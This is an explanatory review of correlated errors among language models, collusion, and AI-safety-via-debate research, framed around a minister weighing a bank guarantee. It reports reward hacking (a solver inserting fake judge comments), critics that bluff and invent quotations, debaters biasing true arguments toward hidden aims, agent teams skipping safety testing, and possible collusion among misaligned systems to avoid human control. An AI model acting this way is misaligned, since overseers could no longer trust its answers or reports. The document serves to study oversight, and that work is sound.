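Goldman argued that a follower who would agree with a guru regardless of the truth adds no evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that this is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. He gives a qualified defense of "going by the numbers", or counting how many experts are on each side.

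People who cannot judge an advisor's answers may still have chosen a good advisor. Suppose a central bank tested ten AI systems and adopted the one that a minister also uses. The bank's copy will agree with the minister's whether or not the advice is right, but the bank's choice is still evidence that the system is good, since the bank would probably have rejected a poor one.

The minister should count that evidence only once. If nine other ministries bought the system because the central bank had, their agreement adds almost no evidence. Economists call this an information cascade, in which each newcomer sensibly copies the people before them, so many adopters may be relying on the judgment of the first few. Coady uses the research on cascades to explain what is right in Goldman's principle.

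### How often language models share mistakes

Correlated errors are mistakes that several advisors tend to make on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for them in 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

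Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. But if the trend is real, the best systems a minister can buy may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

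Developers train their models on much the same internet text and use similar methods to make them helpful. They also sometimes train one model on another's answers, which can pass on its mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. Copying would explain the matching answers, but the figures alone can't prove that it happened.

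Shared errors also appear in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure is hard to interpret because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked random numbers between 30 and 70 percent would have errors correlated at about 0.95. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared bias. Three such advisors could all exaggerate the risk of a bank run, for example.

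Knowing how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to predict how often a whole panel will. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2 percent) that every model got wrong. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1 percent. The best model scored only 83.6 percent, surprisingly low for such strong systems, so some of the 17 may be grading errors.

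It also matters whether the question comes with a list of possible answers. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without such a list. With the list, at least one model got each question right. Without it, there were ten questions that no model got right. When dozens of models choose from four options, one will often guess correctly, but the minister's policy questions don't come with four options that are certain to include the right one.

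Repeated answers from a single model are even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed tests in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. At least 40 of the 50 answers matched in 77 percent of the tests, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those.

### Panels that barely beat their best member

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth about

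9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of a panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. On two similar sets of questions, the panel did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on the items where people agreed most, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes.

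Other tests had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always pick the correct answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges and gave them the reference answers. The best three-model jury scored 89.61 percent, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single judge.

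These comparisons are slightly unfair to panels because the researchers identified the best model from the same answers they were scoring. A ministry has to choose an advisor before the correct answers are known. If it has no good evidence about which advisor is best, a vote protects it from picking the worst. But it shouldn't let several weaker advisors outvote one that it has good evidence is the best.

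Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used a formula that separates accuracy from correlation. If two advisors wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

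One of their tests read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. In that test, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If two advisors each accept 10 percent of false claims, this would reduce the share of false claims they both accept from 4.2 percent to 3.3 percent. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.0 percent. In the test itself, shared errors fell only from 9.8 percent to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the verdicts they rose slightly.

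Consistency checks can also reveal some shared errors. The staff could ask two advisors separately whether bank A has more cash than bank B, and then whether it has less. If both advisors say yes both times, they must have made the same error. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could show that at least 11 percent were. The check misses cases where both advisors accept the false claim and reject the true one.

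A model used to mark the advisor's work may also give higher marks to an advisor that makes similar mistakes. When Goel and colleagues used a large Qwen model as a judge, it marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. People may also disagree with an answer that several models agree on. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that diagnosed students' difficulties from tutoring conversations agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with human reviewers. The reviewers could have been wrong, but the models' agreement could not show whether they were.

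### Why teams of agents check less

Advisors that work together can also fail by leaving the checking to each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine. Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to balance catching at least 95 percent of cases against keeping costs low, and no program could fully meet both goals.

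With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice the missed cases or try to fix the problem. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap across models. The pattern was less clear in a second task of building a news recommender, where Mythos Preview's team trailed by only 3 points.

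Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it. A single agent's choice about how to trade lives against money is a debatable standard, since the agent may be wrong, but failing to test the finished program is a fault under any standard. If the minister's advisors each check one claim in the summary, one of them should also have to examine the whole recommendation and be able to send it back.

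### What rival interests can bring out

So far the advisors have made honest mistakes. If they have interests of their own, the minister needs to know what each would gain by misleading the ministry. Economists study this with models of "cheap talk", messages that take no effort or money to send and that the listener can't verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982.

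Suppose the right size for a rescue fund is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 billion, and only the advisor can determine it. The advisor's maker always wants 10 billion more than the right amount. If the minister believed exact figures, the advisor would add 10 billion to each one. But it could still truthfully report whether the right amount is above or below 30 billion. The minister would then choose the middle of the reported range, which is 15 billion for "below" and 65 billion for "above". When the right amount is exactly 30 billion, the maker wants 40 billion, which is equally far from both. The maker therefore prefers the smaller fund when the right amount is below 30 billion and the larger one when it is above, so it has no reason to make the advisor lie.

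The minister learns something, but much less than the advisor knows. If the maker wanted at least 25 billion too much, the advisor could not credibly communicate anything.

Advisors can reveal more if the minister can verify what they disclose. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need a rival advisor. For example, a skeptical minister who thinks to ask whether the failing bank has pledged its bonds to other lenders can assume that it has if the bank's advisor doesn't prove otherwise.

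A rival advisor can help by raising the matter unprompted. If its maker wants the bank to close, the rival has a strong reason to point to the record of the pledges, which the staff can then open. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, this works only if at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Milgrom and Roberts warn that competition is not generally enough for a poorly informed decision-maker unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

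The direction of the advisors' biases matters even more when claims can't be verified, as with the 70 percent chance of a run. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes two perfectly informed experts who speak one after the other. The decision-maker never gains by consulting the second expert if both are biased in the same direction, but always gains by consulting both if their biases are opposed. Even then, the decision-maker doesn't learn everything the experts know unless they can also rebut each other.

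Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased experts can reveal much more when a decision has several parts. Suppose one advisor's maker wants too large a rescue fund but has no bias about how to divide it between large and small banks. The other's maker wants to favor small banks but has no bias about the total. The minister should ask the first advisor only how to divide the money and the second only how much to spend. To do this, the minister must know which part of the decision each maker is biased about.

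A leader who doesn't know how biased the advisors are may be better off consulting only one. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) models a decision-maker who can't tell whether each expert is moderately or extremely biased. In this model, a second opinion can leave the decision-maker worse off if they are worried enough about extreme bias.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) offers a more hopeful result. It models a user who consults several misaligned AI systems. If some mix of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own, competition among them can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would. For example, a minister who cares about both savers and taxpayers might consult one advisor that cares only about savers and another that cares only about taxpayers. But if the minister also cares about small firms' access to credit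 and neither advisor does, their advice may neglect it.

### Choosing rivals, and the risk of collusion

Advisors from rival companies are useful only on questions where the companies' interests conflict. If the minister asks which of two AI developers should win a government contract, each company benefits when its system exposes the other's weaknesses. But both companies may want the same answer on whether to regulate all AI developers strictly. In that case, Krishna and Morgan's result implies that a second biased opinion adds nothing.

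The same applies to political parties. An advisor chosen by the opposition would reveal that the government had ignored warnings about the bank, but might not if the opposition had also ignored them when it was in power. An advisor from a rival state might reveal what every domestic party prefers to hide. But that state might want the country to choose badly, in which case the minister should use only the evidence the staff can verify. The ministry would also have to consider what confidential banking data it was giving the rival.

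Two advisors with opposed interests can reveal only what at least one of them knows. If both trust the same falsified accounts, neither can expose the fraud, even with an incentive to do so.

All of these arguments fail if the advisors collude. The companies could agree not to have their systems expose each other's errors. Advisors that work on many of the same decisions could reach the same arrangement without an explicit agreement, if each overlooks the other's errors and expects the same in return. Misaligned systems from different makers might share an interest in avoiding tighter human control. Copies of one model might cooperate without communicating, because each could predict what the other would do.

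The ministry can make collusion harder by keeping the advisors from communicating, hiding which system wrote which text, and rewarding an advisor for each serious error it exposes in another's work. It can also plant errors. Suppose the staff insert 20 mistakes into old reports and the reviewing advisor finds 16, a detection rate of 80 percent. If tonight's recommendation had a 10 percent chance of containing a serious error, and the reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls to

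(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 percent.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer is as likely to report a real error as a planted one and never raises false alarms. If the planted errors are clumsy, a reviewer colluding with the first advisor could recognize and report them while ignoring the advisor's deliberate errors. To make that less likely, the staff could have a third system write the planted errors in the first advisor's style.

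### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

If all the advisors favor the guarantee, the minister can order one to oppose it. Organizations have long used human devil's advocates this way. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups of business students analyzed a company's strategy. Groups that used a devil's advocate or debated two opposing plans made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again, which may be why leaders seldom keep using devil's advocates or formal debates. A 1990 review of laboratory studies by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply taking an expert's advice.

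Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001, people produced more and better ideas after facing a sincere dissenter than after facing a devil's advocate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that both kinds of dissent made groups of managers and employees less likely to seek only information that supported their first choice, but sincere dissent had a larger effect. In a later study of groups choosing a job candidate, the same team found that disagreement led to better decisions even when nobody had initially favored the best candidate. These were mostly short exercises with little at stake, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to a cabinet in a crisis.

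If the staff tell an AI system to play devil's advocate against the guarantee, its opposition is not evidence that the guarantee is wrong, though it may point to a pledge or a past failure that the staff can check. The minister has more reason to hesitate if a system opposes the guarantee when asked a neutral question, particularly if its record is as good as the other systems'. But the staff should report how many systems they asked, because if they kept asking until one disagreed, the minister should judge the dissent mainly by the facts it brings up.

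## How debate between AI systems is meant to expose errors

An AI system that opposes the guarantee may look harder for real flaws if its reward depends on convincing someone of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a training method on this idea. Two AI systems play a game in front of a human judge:

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They are free to give the same one.
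3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains whatever the loser loses.

Developers would have a model play both sides of many such debates and train it toward the answers that won. If honest answers win, the model should learn to give them, and its users could then rely on its answers without running a debate. A ministry could also hold a debate on the night it needs advice, with its staff as the judge.

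### Narrowing a claim about 4,096 loans

Suppose the minister asks whether the failing bank is solvent, and the answer depends on 4,096 property loans. The advisor predicts that the loans will bring in 30 billion, enough to cover the bank's debts. A rival system predicts 27 billion, which is not enough. The staff can't value all the loans overnight.

The advisor must say how much of its total comes from each half of the list, and it answers 16 billion and 14 billion. The rival disputes the first figure and says that half comes to 14 billion. The advisor then splits those 2,048 loans in the same way, and the rival again picks a half to dispute. After twelve rounds, they disagree about a single loan.

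An AI advisor says the lender will recover 40 million on a loan because the borrower's office building has a reliable tenant. A rival AI objects that the tenant has stopped paying rent. The advisor cites a lease that runs until 2030, and the rival replies that the tenant went bankrupt in March. The staff check the public insolvency register, find the tenant's name and decide for the rival.

If the advisor's total is 3 billion too high, its total for at least one half of the list must be at least 1.5 billion too high, so a rival that knows the true values can always find a half to dispute. Repeating the halving leads to a single loan that is at least 730,000 too high. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers lie below a very large number, and the judge tests only one number at the end.

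Debates stay short because they follow a single line of argument, and a debater that switches to a new one loses. But the judge shouldn't stop as soon as the answer seems obvious. In one example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and then Alaska sounds better until the second mentions a two-week express passport service. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

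### What a weak judge could decide in theory

Debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An advisor that lies about the loans has to defend a false figure in every round, while its rival only has to find one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues don't claim to have proved this for human judges, and say it needs to be tested for each kind of question.

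"AI safety via debate" proves a result about an idealized judge that can carry out only short checks. Alone, the judge can settle few questions. It can settle more if an AI system proposes an answer for it to check, like a finished Sudoku grid, and each further round of objection and reply extends the range. If the number of rounds can grow as fast as some fixed power of the question's length, the judge can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a limited amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than what the judge could settle alone, but nobody has proved it.

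The board game Go shows how this is possible. An amateur looking at a half-finished game can't tell which side would win with perfect play. But two perfect players can settle the question by finishing the game, and the amateur only has to count the score. Similarly, two debaters who disagree about the result of a trillion-step calculation can narrow the dispute to a single step by halving the section in question about 40 times.

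The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never overlook a winning reply, and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the proof as an analogy. They worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and that some arguments may need concepts the judge doesn't have.

Forecasts add another difficulty because they involve chance. Suppose the advisor simulates how a panic spreads from one saver to the next. If it can choose how each random event turns out, it can reach an outcome that would almost never happen through steps that each look plausible, so the rival would have no single step to object to.

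In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had a program identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. About half of this gain disappeared when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, so a ministry should make both sides state their answers before debating. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them, so the experiment didn't test whether debate exposes false statements about the evidence.

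### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a serious problem that appeared when people debated physics questions under rules like these. A dishonest debater could often build an argument so large that the honest debater couldn't find the fatal error in it. The paper calls these obfuscated arguments.

A simple example uses a number so large that nobody can factor it in practice. A quick test shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the debate will almost always end on a small range that contains no factor. The judge checks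 that range and rules for the dishonest debater.

Barnes and Christiano also describe a general strategy for the dishonest debater. The debater picks a supporting statement that is probably true if its answer is right, and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the statement is true and implies its answer, then defends the statement in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

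The judge has no good rule for such cases. If a debater loses whenever it can't locate the flaw, obfuscated arguments win. But if it can win by saying that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere, it can defeat true arguments too. Debate was supposed to improve on random checks because the rival would know where to look for errors, but the rival doesn't know where to look in an obfuscated argument.

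This is likely to matter for policy advice. An experienced bank supervisor may recognize a failing bank but be unable to break that judgment into small steps a minister could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar problem for AI systems, whose short arguments can become impossibly long when rewritten in steps people can judge. The system may then be unable to find errors in the long version because it reached its conclusion another way.

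Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it fail. Later work has developed both options.

### Arguments that people could check in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater writes out its entire argument. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needn't grow with the length of the argument.

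One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater excludes a study and predicts that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other debater objects, human raters assess that study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

The method also prevents the advisor from rigging a simulated panic. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine how each chance event turns out, so neither side can choose the result.

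These guarantees hold only under demanding conditions. People must be able, at least in principle, to check the whole argument, and the debater must be able to write it all out. Superhuman advice could qualify if people would be able to follow the reasoning given years instead of hours, but not if it rests on concepts they lack. The conclusion also must not depend too much on small shifts in people's judgments, because the number of judgments required grows with the square of this sensitivity. The proofs also take human judgment as the standard of correctness, so if most people are wrong about how savers behave, the debate will lead to the wrong answer.

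*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the advisor writes out a calculation with about a million simple steps and the rival names one as wrong. The judge reads 20 bits (ones and zeros) to learn which step is disputed, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and three more for the step's result and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the calculation would add only one bit. The paper proves that similarly little reading is enough for every question that debate can efficiently decide.

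This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It also covers only how much the judge must read, not how difficult the material is. The minister's staff could find the disputed step in seconds and then spend all night judging whether savers will believe the guarantee.

### Arguments that survive some mistakes

The other option is to accept only robust arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge, says whether it is too high or too low, and gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was.

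Suppose the prover splits a false argument into ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The claim the prover challenges will probably be true, so the estimate is only 10 points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover receives very little reward, and the estimator can still say that the argument as a whole fails.

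A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many claims. An honest prover is therefore sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its claims are unlikely to change its conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, most studies will still support it even if a tenth of them are flawed. A mathematical proof is not stable, because one false step invalidates it. The method rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. Rejecting a true argument is safer in training than accepting a false one, but it could deprive the minister of good advice.

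An early version of this work had an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability. Its guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so it gives a minister little assurance about the answer to a single question.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) extended the guarantee to individual questions. The rival can win by showing that the advisor's argument is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise, it picks one of the smaller claims to dispute. Suppose the advisor says that 66 of 99 past deposit guarantees were cheap, and concludes that most were. If that conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false, so picking one at random gives the rival about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the advisor claims only 50 of 99, a single false claim could overturn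 the conclusion, and the rival might have to check all 50 to find it. Under these rules, the advisor loses for making such a fragile argument.

The chance of catching a lie shrinks if each claim rests on further claims of the same kind. With three levels, it is about 1 in 64 per debate, so the rival would need about 190 debates to have a 95 percent chance of catching the advisor, still far fewer than the 970,000 claims (99³) at the bottom level. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better using only people's answers to questions as evidence of human judgment.

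The minister's advisor could often meet this standard, for example by showing that the guarantee is worthwhile under most plausible estimates of the banks' losses. But if the banks are only barely solvent, there may be no robust argument that they are solvent, in which case this kind of debate couldn't establish it.

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can mislead the judge about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win with any of several true arguments and choose the ones that serve a hidden aim. The advisor might correctly argue that the bank is insolvent, using evidence that also favors the rescue plan its maker prefers. In the 2023 method, the judge accepts estimates that are close enough, so a debater can bias each one slightly without losing. Holland and colleagues showed that the information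 a debater conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for small deviations that persist from round to round, which limits how much a debater can bias its estimates but gives the judge more work.

### What happens when models learn to debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of debate as a training method. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a judge model's verdicts as rewards. Models trained this way are prone to reward hacking, or earning rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

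The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. In ordinary training, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether its answer was right. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued against the answer, and the judge read both the answer and the criticism.

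Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and well before the end of training it did this in nearly every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability is more valuable than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

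The critic learned to sway the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored long texts. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic in that experiment also exploited the judge with spurious objections, although the solver became more accurate.

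Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely confirmed them and sometimes quibbled about the wording of a problem instead. When they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the critic invented quotations and made accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though the solver also started using capitals and making accusations.

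Another of their tests casts some doubt on the assumption that lies are easy to refute. They rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whatever it was, but it improved only slowly. When they trained the same model just to tell right solutions from wrong ones, it learned to do so accurately. The critic therefore seems to have struggled to persuade the judge, which may have changed its verdict too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from.

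*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when a critic helps a judge, without training either one. It compares debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. The consultants defend their own answers, which makes the comparison fairer to consultancy than in many studies, where consultants must defend an assigned answer that may be wrong.

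In three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings, where the debaters were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize the debaters' objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to show that these two conditions explain the difference, since the pairings that benefited were also the most capable.

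Extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to these judges, but a reply did help the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. This may be because training had taught the critic in that experiment to bluff, so the judge needed to see a response to its arguments.

A ministry could test for both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions with old reports that contain known errors. It would check whether the critic finds errors that the judge misses, and whether the judge opens the records the critic cites. But both experiments used problems in mathematics, programming and logic that have definite answers. A bluff may be much harder to expose in a dispute about a prediction, such as what savers will do on Monday.

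## Experiments on debate with human judges

The ministry's staff would have to judge any debate it held about the guarantee. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people answer questions more accurately after hearing AI systems, or other people, argue both sides. They use questions with known answers, so they can count how often the judges are right.

### Short debates that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each writer argued for one of two answers to a question about the plot, included up to three short quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge picked that answer. The 194 judges could see the whole story, but for only 90 seconds.

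The judges did worst when they had only the story, and best when they had the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments did not help. In a later survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, but they were no more or less accurate than the others.

The writers had argued without seeing each other's case, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong one. Parrish and colleagues' follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments. Judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

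### Judges who could not read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used similar questions but hid the story from the judges. The debaters could read the story and reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Their access to the story stood in for the advantage a superhuman system would have over a human judge. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

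The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges gave a probability for each answer after every round. The researchers scored the final probabilities with a proper scoring rule and deducted a little for each extra round.

The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The judge had to work out whether the consultant's answer was right.

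Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. If the two procedures were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies. The average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by ending the session at the start with an answer of "50 percent".

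The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52 percent of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts after debate, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 33 percent the judge had ended the debate too soon.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the people did. It was also bad at deceiving judges, and an opponent helps judges more when the advisor is good at deceiving them. Judges of its consultancies were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Dishonest human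 consultants fooled their judges 40 percent of the time.

The experiment was small, and the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they started collecting debates. The participants changed over that period, which could explain part of the difference in results between debate and consultancy.

### More persuasive debaters

Debate between AI systems did help in an experiment published a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid science fiction stories from the judges and let the debaters reveal verified quotations. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For every turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge.

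Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy and 60 percent with no help. In earlier research, people who could read the stories in full scored about 89 percent on a similar set of questions. The researchers chose the judges by training 30 people and keeping the 21 who did best in a test phase.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were, this time with AI models as judges. The judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because the added skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. With more persuasive consultants, their accuracy fell.

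This matters for training because developers can measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers. If making debaters more persuasive also makes verdicts more accurate, developers could improve both on questions that nobody can grade. But choosing the best of 16 drafts exploits a judge's weaknesses far less than training does, and the critics that Google DeepMind trained in 2026 learned to bluff.

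### What a hidden text leaves out

Hiding the story makes the judge less informed than the debaters but no worse at reasoning. A judge with an hour and a copy of the story could usually answer the question alone. People judging superhuman advice, however, may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the argument.

In the bank case, a hidden contract would work much like a hidden story. If the failing bank has pledged its bonds to other lenders, a rival advisor can quote the contract, and the staff will immediately understand it. A quote can't settle the dispute over whether savers will believe the guarantee, because no document contains the answer.

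Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not hold for larger gaps in knowledge or for differences in reasoning skill. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zachary Kenton and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2024. It also reports that when Kenton's team used AI models as judges and hid no information from them, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

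### Judges with views on COVID-19

The judges in the story experiments also had no reason to prefer one answer, since they had never heard of the characters. But a finance minister may already be convinced that bailouts are wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested people with existing opinions about COVID-19.

The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half skeptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after reading three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, and they could ask questions. The debaters and consultants could cite scientific sources the researchers gave them. The researchers ran 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

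| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
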